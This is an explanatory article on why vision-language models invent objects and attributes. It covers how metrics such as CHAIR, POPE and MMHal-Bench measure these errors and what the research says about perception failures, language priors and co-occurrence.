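# Why vision-language models invent objects and attributes, and how rewording a prompt exposes unstable answers

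## What counts as hallucination in a vision-language model, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. Many papers call the same thing a large vision-language model (LVLM) or multimodal large language model (MLLM). People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and describe surroundings to users who cannot see. The replies are usually fluent, but some describe things that are not in the image, or give the wrong colour, number or material for things that are. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

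One proposed way to check a doubtful answer is to reword the question and distrust the answer if it changes. How useful this check is depends on what causes the errors and what counts as an error.

### From image to words

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them, as *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes. One example is LLaVA, an open model used in many experiments on hallucination. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists LLaVA's parts.

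The vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what is in and around the patch. LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The connector then converts each patch vector into the format of the language model's word vectors. In LLaVA, the connector is a single linear layer, or one matrix multiplication. The language model (Vicuna, in LLaVA's case) receives the converted patches and the words of the prompt as a single sequence of vectors.

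The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, express this as a product of probabilities, one for each token of the answer. In simplified notation:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid v, u) = \prod_{k=1}^{r} P(a_k \mid v,\, u,\, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

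Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens (the converted patches), $u$ for the prompt, and $a_1$ to $a_r$ for the $r$ tokens of the answer. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token (the most likely one, in greedy decoding), appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The formula sets no minimum for how much the image must influence the answer. The probability of the next word depends on the visual tokens, the prompt and the words the model has already written, and the last two can make a word likely on their own. The model's language prior is the probability it would assign to each word from text alone. If the model writes "chair" as the fifth word of an answer, every later word depends on "chair" in the same way as it depends on the prompt, whether or not the photograph contains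 a chair.

Engineers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text separately, then align the two on captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on questions and instructions about images. This last stage has far less data than instruction training for text-only models. According to Sun and colleagues, LLaVA has 150,000 image dialogues, all synthetic, while Flan, a collection for instructing text-only models, has more than 100 million examples.

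### Objects, attributes and relations

A photograph might show a kitchen with no chair. A wooden table stands in the middle, with two white cups and a green bottle on it, and a cat lies on the floor beside it.

A model that describes "a table with a chair next to it" commits an object hallucination: it states that an object is in the image when it is not. If it makes the cups red, or counts three of them, or turns the table into a metal one, that is an attribute hallucination, because the object is real and the property is not. And if it puts the cat on the table, both objects are real and the relation between them is wrong. Leaving the bottle out of a description is none of these. A caption is a summary, and nobody expects it to be complete. (A plain "no" to "Is there a bottle?" is of course an error, but it is a miss and not an invention.)

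Papers draw the lines between these types differently. *HALC* (2024), a paper on reducing object hallucination, tests its method on parts of MME, a broad benchmark for VLMs. *HALC* groups existence and counting under objects, and position and colour under attributes and relations. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) treats all four as object-related hallucination. So one paper's rate of "object hallucination" may include wrong counts and colours that another paper leaves out.

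### Counting absent objects in captions

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced. It works on MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked every instance of 80 kinds of object. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, maps synonyms onto the 80 categories ("player" becomes "person") and compares the result with the objects that are really there. It computes two ratios:

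$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues show a photograph of a woman on the phone, which one captioning model described with an invented detail, that she was sitting on a bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so one of its three objects is invented, which makes CHAIR$_i$ 1/3 and CHAIR$_s$ 1. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of overlap with human-written captions. Another model's caption, which had the woman and the phone right and no bench, scored only 0.54. Because the older scores could reward invented objects, researchers wanted a separate count of them.

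CHAIR scores depend on caption length, and the matching program misses many objects. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption" of each image and, in a separate run, for "a brief description". The two requests mean nearly the same thing, but the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The second request produced captions about 40% longer, which left more room for error. A model can also do well on CHAIR by writing very little. InstructBLIP, another open model, scored below 4% on both requests with captions of about eight words. When Datta and Sundararaman checked LLaVA's captions for 100 images by hand, they found that rule-based matching had identified only 59% of the objects mentioned in the captions.

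A more basic objection is that CHAIR treats every mention of an object as a claim that the object is in the picture. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) dispute this in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. A caption of the kitchen might include "a table for people to eat at". The word "people" explains what the table is for, yet CHAIR would record a hallucinated person. Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and find four kinds: purposes (as in the table example), depictions ("a painting of a ship"), negations ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control"). They gathered 25,497 mentions from captions by five VLMs and had GPT-4o judge, from the text alone, whether each one was a claim that the object was present. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time. CHAIR counted roughly half of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations.

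Whether this matters depends on how good the model is. In LLaVA-1.5's captions of random images, 1.3% of mentions are non-assertive, and 28.2% of the rest are hallucinated. That is less than one false alarm per hundred mentions, which is negligible beside some 28 real hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open model, 5.0% of mentions are non-assertive and 6.6% of the rest are hallucinated, which gives two to three false alarms and about six real hallucinations per hundred mentions. These estimates are rough because Hsu and colleagues measured CHAIR's mistakes on a sample in which they had deliberately included more non-assertive mentions. As models improve, false alarms may make up more of their CHAIR scores, and a correction method could lower the score just by making a model hedge less.

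### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues designed POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, to measure hallucination without using captions. The model gets an image and a question such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the evaluator only has to read the "yes" or "no" answer. The standard version asks six questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

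The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version uses any absent objects, so the kitchen photograph might prompt a question about a giraffe. The popular version uses the absent objects that appear most often in the whole collection, such as a person. The adversarial version uses those that most often occur together with what is in the picture, such as the chair. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the larger edition now in use, which adds two more image collections for a total of 27,000 questions.

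Papers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. Readers have to convert these percentages back into counts to see the pattern of errors. *Decoding by Perturbation* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting answers with altered prompts, reports that the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 has a precision of 65.7%, a recall of 90.7% and an accuracy of 71.7% on the adversarial version.

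Take 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones. Recall gives about 91 correct yeses and 9 misses. If those 91 are 65.7% of all the yeses, there are 90.7 / 0.657 ≈ 138 yeses in total, and about 47 of them are false. That leaves 53 correct noes, and (91 + 53) / 200 is the reported accuracy, give or take rounding. So the model makes some 56 errors, and five out of six are unwarranted yeses. The same arithmetic works for the other two versions:

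| Absent objects | Precision | Recall | Correct yeses per 100 present | False yeses per 100 absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.3% | 90.8% | 91 | 24 |
| Popular | 71.1% | 90.7% | 91 | 37 |
| Adversarial | 65.7% | 90.7% | 91 | 47 |

Only the false yeses move. They double between an arbitrary absent object and one that would fit the scene.

Earlier models were far more biased towards "yes". In the 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, the first LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial questions, and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all of them. Always answering "yes" gives 50% accuracy but a misleadingly respectable F1 of 66.7%. This also undermines one of the arguments for POPE. To show that the test is robust to phrasing, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the question in four wordings and got F1 scores between 66.7% and 68.7%, a much smaller spread than CHAIR's. But a model that always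 answers "yes" would get almost the same F1 score however the question was worded.

Not all models lean towards "yes". In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 newer open models on POPE, where half of the labels are "yes", and 12 of the models answered "yes" to fewer than half of the questions. PaliGemma2-3B, for instance, missed objects that were present far more often than it invented absent ones.

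Neuhaus and Hein mainly examined POPE's labels. Two people rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong (a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli) and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong, mostly because the original annotators had missed a small or half-hidden object. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. Many models now get more than 90% right on both present and absent objects, so differences of a point or two on POPE may be due to label errors as much as to the models' performance.

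A model's yes/no answers may not predict what it would write unprompted. Li and colleagues compared the two and found close agreement. Of 1,445 objects that the model MiniGPT-4 denied when asked, only 5 appeared in its captions. Agreement was weaker in the other direction, with MiniGPT-4 confirming 961 of the 1,034 objects it had put in captions. Sun and colleagues also saw yes/no results disagree with longer descriptions, so they built a test with open questions.

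### Grading free answers

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions of eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and overall description. Its photographs come from the validation and test sets of OpenImages. *Socratic Questioning* (2025) explains that this was done to avoid images used to train the models. One question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle in the photograph is parked with nobody on it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 6, and any answer scoring below 3 counts as hallucinated.

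By this standard, Jia and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 59.4% for LLaVA-1.5 and 93.8% for InstructBLIP, which had scored well on CHAIR with its eight-word captions. These rates don't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues chose questions that an earlier LLaVA had answered incorrectly. The test also has only 96 questions, so the 59.4% rate (57 questions) has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Only a dozen or so of the questions concern attributes. Researchers have measured wrong colours and materials much less than invented objects.

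### How often do current models hallucinate?

*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison that includes commercial models. It uses 124 generated scenes, each containing an out-of-place object, and a second version of each scene with an expected object erased. Models answer yes/no questions about both versions, and some questions follow a misleading remark such as "I am certain there is no [object]". Gemini 3 Flash Preview got 88.5% right, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B got only 37.7%, which is worse than chance, and this is possible because the remarks push models towards the wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is another model that leans towards "no". It answered "yes" to only 27.6% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for 60%.

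Commercial models of early 2026 had an error rate of 11% to 15% on edited pictures with misleading text, far lower than LLaVA-1.5's, but that range can't be applied to ordinary photographs. For ordinary photographs, Hsu and colleagues tested only open models. In four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they found that 5.7% to 8.9% of asserted objects were absent. Those figures may be a little high, because the counts rely on MSCOCO's labels and annotators overlook some objects.

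Much of the research on causes and remedies uses open models of about 7 billion parameters, very often LLaVA-1.5-7B, because many of the methods need the model's logits or internal activations, which outside researchers can read freely only in open models. But LLaVA-1.5 invents objects three to five times as often as the newer open models in the same count, so findings about it need retesting before anyone applies them to the systems most people use.

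## Does the model fail to see the object, or fail to use what it sees?

When a vision-language model reports a chair in a kitchen that has none, the fault could lie in either half of the model. In the perception explanation, the vision encoder and connector pass on an inaccurate representation of the image, in which some patch of the kitchen resembles a chair. In the prior explanation, the representation is accurate, but the language model overrides it because rooms with tables usually have chairs. Two papers on LLaVA-1.5 reach nearly opposite conclusions about these explanations.

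The rewording test changes the text but not the image, so an error in the patch vectors may persist under every wording.

### The evidence for priors

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, first checked whether the encoder was at fault. They took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE, on MSCOCO photographs, and tested the CLIP encoder alone on them. CLIP also has a text encoder, so a question about an elephant can become the caption "A photo of an elephant". They then used the cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the image's vector, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction, to judge whether an elephant was there. CLIP got 83% of these questions right, and Ren and colleagues concluded that the encoder can detect the object in cases where the full model fails.

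Their other figures weaken that conclusion. CLIP's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If "positive" means that the object is present, these numbers are consistent only if about 82% of the questions concern present objects. In a set of 1,000 questions, that would be 817 about present objects and 183 about absent ones. CLIP would correctly answer "yes" to 803 of the first group and wrongly answer "yes" to about 156 of the second, leaving 27 correct noes. So CLIP was right on only 15% of the absent objects, and answering "yes" every time would have scored 82%, about one point less than CLIP did. A similarity score becomes a yes or no only through a cutoff, and a low cutoff produces this pattern.

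The check shows that CLIP detected many real objects that LLaVA then reported as absent, but it provides little evidence about invented objects. It also bypasses the connector, so it can't show whether information is lost there.

Their second measurement compares the model's output with and without the image. Let $p_m$ be the probabilities for the next word when the model has the image and the question, and $p_u$ the probabilities when its language model has the question alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

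$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_w p_m(w)\,\log\frac{p_m(w)}{p_u(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the image makes no difference. On POPE questions, it was 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered incorrectly. The reverse divergence and a symmetric version show the same pattern. Wrong answers are therefore closer to what the model would have produced without the image. In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" whether or not it gets the picture.

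But a low divergence has two possible causes. A strong prior can override a good visual signal, or the encoder can provide so little useful information that only the prior remains.

Ren and colleagues then tested a correction. Its simplest form doubles the logits obtained with the image and subtracts the logits obtained without it. A refined version corrects more strongly where the two outputs are similar. The method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE by up to 6.45 percentage points. This is evidence that the text-only leaning lowers accuracy, though on yes/no questions some of the gain may come from cancelling a general bias towards one answer.

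### The evidence for perception

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of the image a model attends to when it names an object that isn't there. It uses attention weights, the numbers that set how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, when the model names a real object, most of its attention to the image falls on the patches that show the object.

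One photograph shows a fruit stand, on which LLaVA-1.5 reported apples and oranges that weren't there. Che and colleagues set the 14 patch vectors that those words had attended to most to zero and ran the model again. The apples and oranges disappeared, and kiwis, which really were on the stand, took their place. Zeroing just three patches, all on a papaya, had the same effect. A technique known as the logit lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into the nearest vocabulary words, gave "apple" and "orange" for those three patches. (It reads vectors inside the language model, so it can't settle whether the encoder or the language model put the apple there.)

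They repeated this on 200 photographs, chosen because LLaVA reliably invents something in each. Zeroing the five most attended patches for each invented object removed 74% of the 284 invented objects. Zeroing eight patches removed about 80% of the invented objects and only 10% of the real ones. The effect is smaller on ordinary photographs, where the method also has to identify the suspect objects, and the share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.6% to 38.8%.

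The paper's most quoted claim, that visual bias causes 80% of the changes in object hallucination and language priors cause 8.6%, comes from a different experiment. Che and colleagues added random (Gaussian) noise to the 200 photographs. They chose 300 noise steps, which removed most of the visual information but still let the model write meaningful text. They considered a factor the dominant cause of an invented object if changing that factor made the object disappear or change.

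After the noise, 20% of the original inventions remained in the captions. Che and colleagues attribute the 80% that disappeared to visual bias. Of the inventions that remained, 43% also persisted when patches were zeroed. These are attributed to language priors and make up 8.6% of the original inventions (0.20 × 0.43). The remaining 11.4% are classified as "others".

The rule that classifies an invented object as visual bias if it disappears when noise is added to the image can misidentify the cause. An error can depend on several conditions, and removing any one of them can make it disappear. Suppose the model correctly sees a kitchen table, writes "a table", and then adds a chair because the two words often appear together. If noise hides the table, the caption no longer mentions the table or the chair. The rule then classifies the chair as visual bias, even though it came from the language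 prior.

Two other features of the method also raise the share of inventions counted as visual bias. Noise shortens the captions, which removes some inventions simply because there is less text. And an invented object counts as a language prior only if it survives two tests, but as visual bias if it fails either one. The 80% is best read as the share of inventions that depend on something in the image, which is a much weaker claim than that the model saw wrongly in 80% of cases.

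In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the caption up to the invented word and replace the photograph with a plain grey image. If the model still predicts the invented word, they class the error as language-based, and otherwise as image-sensitive. After "a table with a", the model may well predict "chair" even from a grey image, so this test could class the chair as a language error even though the earlier test classes it as a visual one.

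### Resemblance or association

The examples in *EAZY* show that "visual bias" covers a wide range of errors. In some, the invented object looks like one in the image. A papaya has the colour and texture of an apple, the glass front of a microwave resembles a television, and a black notebook on a desk has the shape of a laptop. In another photograph, LLaVA invented a baseball glove, and its attention for the word "glove" was all on a baseball.

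When a model invents a glove in an image of a baseball, the error comes from co-occurrence, because the two objects don't look alike but often appear together in photographs and captions. Che and colleagues classify co-occurrence under language priors. But zeroing the ball's patches can remove the invented glove, and so can adding noise, so by both tests the error counts as visual.

If many inventions are like the glove, where a patch triggers the error and a learned association completes it, the two papers disagree much less than they seem to. The association may be in the encoder, since CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions and could have picked up that balls and gloves go together. In that case, "vision" and "language" are poor names for the two sides. The noise experiment doesn't separate association from resemblance, so how much of the 80% comes from each is unknown.

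### Do invented words draw less on the image?

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooling the measurements makes a model appear to attend less to the image while it writes an invented word. One might expect lower attention if priors produce the inventions, but the pooled measurements are not evidence of it.

The researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and measured how much attention each object word gave to its 20 most attended image patches, averaged over layers 5 to 18. Attention to the image falls as a caption goes on, for both real and invented objects. At most positions in the caption, words for invented objects give the image at least as much attention as words for real objects. Their overall average is lower because they tend to come late in the caption, when attention to the image is low.

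This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled figures reverses or disappears within the subgroups. The numbers below are made up to show how it works:

| Part of caption | Real-object words | Their average attention | Invented-object words | Their average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Late | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 |
| Whole caption | 100 | 8.8 | 100 | 6.2 |

Invented words get more attention in both halves and less overall.

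Repetition explains the remaining one-point difference within each half. A first mention of an object draws more on the image than a repeated one, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Suppose attention to the image is 11 early and 5 late for first mentions, and 9 and 3 for repeats, whether or not the object exists. If half of the real-object words are repeats and none of the invented ones are, the averages match the table exactly. The pooled figures still differ by 2.6 points, even though attention in this example doesn't depend on whether the object exists.

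The pattern in the actual data is much the same. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared each first mention only with other first mentions at the same position, most of the gap in attention between real and invented objects disappeared. So the total amount of attention is not evidence that the model ignores the image when it invents something.

Finer measurements of attention do help somewhat in detecting invented objects. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector from the attention of individual layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), the model's confidence, and each word's position and repetition. When they used it to correct LLaVA-1.5's captions, 19.4% of the captions still contained an invented object, averaged over three set-ups. The figure was 22.0% without the fine-grained attention and 36.1% without position and repetition.

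Another possibility is that the spread of attention matters more than the amount. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, use a separate program to divide the image into classes $C$ such as sofa, dog and floor. They add up the share of a word's image attention that falls on each class, $p(c)$, and compute

$$\text{SAE} = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{c \in C} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

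The result is 0 if all the attention falls on one class and 1 if it is spread evenly. With three classes, a 90/5/5 split gives 0.36. Grouping by class prevents attention spread across a large sofa from being mistaken for uncertainty just because the sofa covers many patches. In the examples Song and colleagues show, real objects have low values and invented ones have high values, most clearly in the middle layers.

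This measure could miss an invented object like the glove. Che and colleagues found that attention is scattered over the image for some invented objects and fixed on a single misleading region for others. A word that attends only to the baseball would score close to 0, like a real object. Song and colleagues also multiply $1 - \text{SAE}$ by total image attention, which depends heavily on position, to get their final reliability score.

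### How much does a word's position explain?

Chen and colleagues tested how well an object's position in a caption alone predicts whether the model invented it. They ran seven published detectors on captions from six open models and compared them with a baseline that uses neither the image nor the model's internals, and rates an object as more suspect the later it first appears in the caption. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, which is 50% for random guessing.

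Position alone averaged 79.7%, or 80.5% when divided by the caption's length. The best of the seven detectors, which sums the attention to image patches, averaged 81.3%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, length-adjusted position beat all seven, with 84.7% against 84.0% for the best detector. The detectors had a clearer lead on newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, where the best one reached 79.3% and position reached 74.2%.

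Similar scores don't prove that the detectors use position, so Chen and colleagues edited the captions. In one version they deleted the sentences before an object, and in the other they replaced them with filler of similar length, which removes the meaning but keeps the object's position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in suspicion for the detector that sums image attention, and for 98% in one that sums attention to earlier caption words. Both detectors were barely using the image, since they kept most of their accuracy when the researchers replaced the photograph with a grey square.

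Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why inventions come late in a caption, and each fits a different explanation. As a caption grows, the model has more of its own words to extrapolate from, which would implicate the prior. But models also tend to describe large, obvious things first and small, hard-to-see ones later, which points to poor perception. When they asked for the smallest and least obvious things first, inventions moved towards the front of the caption, and the performance of the two attention detectors fell almost to chance on LLaVA-1.5-13B. That favours the perception explanation for at least some errors, although asking for barely visible objects may itself lead the model to make some up.

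### Varying the image and the text separately

Wang and colleagues designed *DO-Bench* to distinguish failing to see an object from failing to use what is seen. For each out-of-place object in their generated scenes, they made two crops, one showing the object with its immediate surroundings and one showing little besides the object. If a model denies the object in the full scene but finds it in a crop, it had trouble seeing the object in the full scene. Their PerceptionAbility score is 100 minus the average miss rate on the two crops.

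To test the effect of priors, they kept the image fixed and varied the text over four levels, from a neutral question to remarks that contradict the image with increasing certainty ("I suspect", "I believe", "I am certain"). PriorRobust is 100 minus the average error over these levels, for present and absent objects together.

| Model | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
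| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP-7B finds cropped objects about as well as GPT-5.2 does, but the remarks change nearly all its answers. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 on PriorRobust, while the older models score 8 and 22. The commercial models' scores are nearly the same in both columns.

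However, neither score isolates what it is meant to measure. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect PerceptionAbility, because every crop contains the object in question. Like the CLIP check, the crops therefore test whether a model misses objects, not whether it invents them. PriorRobust includes errors on the neutral question. Its "prior" is also a claim typed into the prompt, not an expectation learned from text, so a model could resist the claim and still invent a chair whenever it sees a table.

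Wang and colleagues also combined cropping with remarks of varying strength, using four sizes of the InternVL2.5 model and objects that were present in the image. Cropping made the models deny the object less often at every strength of remark, and stronger remarks made them deny it more often in every crop. For most sizes, the two effects were roughly additive. Both causes can therefore affect the same answer, and fixing one does not fix the other.

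### Which errors each explanation accounts for

Poor perception best explains misses that cropping the image fixes, and errors on look-alikes such as the papaya and the microwave. In these cases, the visual information the model uses to answer is weak or misleading, so even a model that relied entirely on the image would answer incorrectly.

Priors best explain answers that stay the same without the picture, such as the seventh dwarf, and caption words that the model still predicts when given a grey image. They also explain why a false remark can overturn a correct answer even though the image hasn't changed.

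When a model invents a glove beside a baseball or a chair beside a table, something in the image starts the error and a learned association completes it. Noise, zeroed patches and corrected logits may therefore each remove the error, and each success looks like proof of a different cause. Such errors probably include many of the extra false "yes" answers that LLaVA-1.5 gives on POPE's adversarial questions.

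## Why are the invented objects usually plausible ones?

On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly says that an absent object is present roughly twice as often when that object usually accompanies something in the picture. In a picture of a kitchen, it is much more likely to invent a chair than a giraffe. This tendency comes from training and affects each word the model chooses.

### How co-occurrence becomes a prior

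A model learning from captions predicts each word from the image and the words before it. Training reduces its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. Suppose that 40% of the training captions continue "a table with a" with "chair", and that the image gives no usable clue. If the model gives "chair" a probability of $p$, and we lump all other words together, its average loss is

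$$L(p) = -0.4\log p - 0.6\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.4$. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the frequency in the captions, which turns co-occurrence into a language prior.

A probability of 40% for "chair" is a reasonable estimate, but greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. If the next most likely word is "vase" at 15%, the model writes "chair" every time and is wrong in 60% of cases.

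Usually the image does give some clue. Bayes' rule shows how an ideal model would combine it with the prior:

$$\frac{P(\text{chair}\mid \text{image, text})}{P(\text{no chair}\mid \text{image, text})} = \frac{P(\text{chair}\mid \text{text})}{P(\text{no chair}\mid \text{text})} \times \frac{P(\text{image}\mid \text{chair, text})}{P(\text{image}\mid \text{no chair, text})}$$

If the text favours a chair in a kitchen by 4 to 1 and the image counts against it by 3 to 1, the combined odds are still 4 to 3 in favour, so the model reports a chair. For a giraffe, the prior odds might be 1 to 10,000. Even if part of the image made a giraffe a hundred times more likely, the odds would only reach 1 to 100. Weak or misleading visual evidence therefore leads a model to invent mainly objects that suit the scene. Real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but any model that adds a prior to visual evidence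 will behave roughly this way. It will also be right about chairs in most kitchens, because most kitchen tables have them.

A high probability for "chair" doesn't reveal whether it came from the prior or the image. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, separate the two by scoring each sentence $c$ of a caption twice, once with the image $I$ and once with an input of zeros, $I_0$:

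$$E(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\Big[\log P(c \mid I, x, h) - \log P(c \mid I_0, x, h)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $h$ the earlier sentences and $|c|$ the number of tokens. A value near zero means the sentence was about as likely without the picture. Han and colleagues cut the caption off at the first sentence that scores below a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, this halved the share of captions with an invented object, from 21.9% to 10.9%. The share of object mentions that were invented fell much less, from 7.1% to 5.8%, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from shorter captions.

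### Co-occurrence, uncertainty and position

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) linked invented objects to co-occurrence, uncertainty and position in the text. They measured all three on captions by MiniGPT-4. Much of the later analysis builds on this paper.

For co-occurrence, let $S(o)$ be the set of descriptions that mention object $o$. A caption with $n_h$ invented and $n_r$ real objects gets the score

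$$\text{CoScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\;\sum_{j \neq i}^{n_h+n_r} \frac{|S(o_i)\cap S(o_j)|}{|S(o_i)|+|S(o_j)|}$$

If 100 descriptions mention a table, 60 mention a chair and 40 mention both, the pair contributes 40/(100 + 60) = 0.25 to a caption's co-occurrence score. On 5,000 MSCOCO images, captions with invented objects tended to score higher than captions without them. The HalluScope benchmark instead uses pointwise mutual information, which corrects for how common each object is.

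However, the formula as printed guarantees that result, because its first sum runs only over invented objects, so a caption with no invented objects scores zero. Zhou and colleagues must have computed something else, because they also report that only 10.6% of MiniGPT-4's cases with above-average scores were hallucinated, and under the printed formula that figure would be 100%. Without the real definition, it is hard to say how strong the link was.

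The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the object's name, $-\log P(o \mid \text{image, prompt, earlier words})$. In one example, MiniGPT-4 described people around a table and invented a window. When it chose that word, "book" had a probability of 17%, "window" 15% and "child" 13%, so "window" had a score of $-\ln 0.15 \approx 1.9$. A word with a probability of 90% would score 0.1. In hand-checked captions of 200 images, most invented objects had high scores and most real ones had low scores. The score is imperfect because a model may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch", which raises the score for either word even when the object is clear.

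Invented objects clustered towards the end of captions. An object's position is its word's place in the caption divided by the caption's length in words, so word 45 of 60 scores 0.75. The pattern held on 5,000 images, on two other image collections and even in short captions by other models.

Zhou and colleagues then used the three factors to train a corrector, LURE. They used GPT-3.5 to add objects to accurate captions that were likely to appear alongside those already described. They also replaced uncertain objects and those mentioned late in the caption with a placeholder, then trained LURE to restore the original captions. LURE reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's captions with an invented object from 26.8% to 19.7%. When they left out one factor at a time, the share was between 21.2% and 22.6%. Each factor therefore helps to find errors, but this doesn't show that it causes them.

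They also offer a proof that less co-occurrence in the training data means fewer errors, but the algebra points the other way. In their simplified model, a fraction $\rho$ of $N$ training samples contains both of two objects, and the score for the second object includes the score for the first. Writing $d$ for the number of dimensions and $A$ for the combined strength of the two objects' signals, their error rate simplifies to

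$$\text{Err} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{A}{\sqrt{A + 2d/(N\rho)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The proof ends with the claim that this rises with $\rho$. It falls. With $A = 4$ and $d/N = 1$, the error is 7.9% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 12.4% at $\rho = 0.25$. The case for co-occurrence has to rest on experiments.

### Taking the companion away

In the best experiment, *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to edit 757 MSCOCO photographs, replacing one object in each with another that rarely occurs in such a scene. For example, they might replace a kitchen table with a surfboard. They then asked whether an absent object that often accompanies the removed one, such as a chair, was in the picture. If the table had been prompting false "yes" answers, removing it should make them less frequent.

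Converting their accuracies into false yeses gives:

| Model | False yeses per 100, original image | False yeses per 100, edited image | Share removed by the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 | 14.6 | 41% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 | 20.5 | 26% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9 | 17.8 | 6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4% |

The effect is large for Kimi-VL but small enough to be due to chance for the two LLaVA models. These figures probably understate the role of co-occurrence, because the edit removes one companion object and leaves the rest of the kitchen, which also suggests a chair. However, the generator may leave traces that affect the answers, although Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand.

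The edit also made the models 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points worse at confirming objects that were still there. This may be because models recognise real objects more easily when the objects that usually appear with them are present, or because the editing damaged neighbouring objects.

Mentioning one object in a caption can also lead the model to invent another that often appeared with it in training. Datta and Sundararaman asked LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, another open model, for brief descriptions of the same 2,000 images from MSCOCO's validation set. Of the objects LLaVA invented, 20% were the most frequent training companion of an object already mentioned in the caption. For mPLUG-Owl, the figure was 16%.

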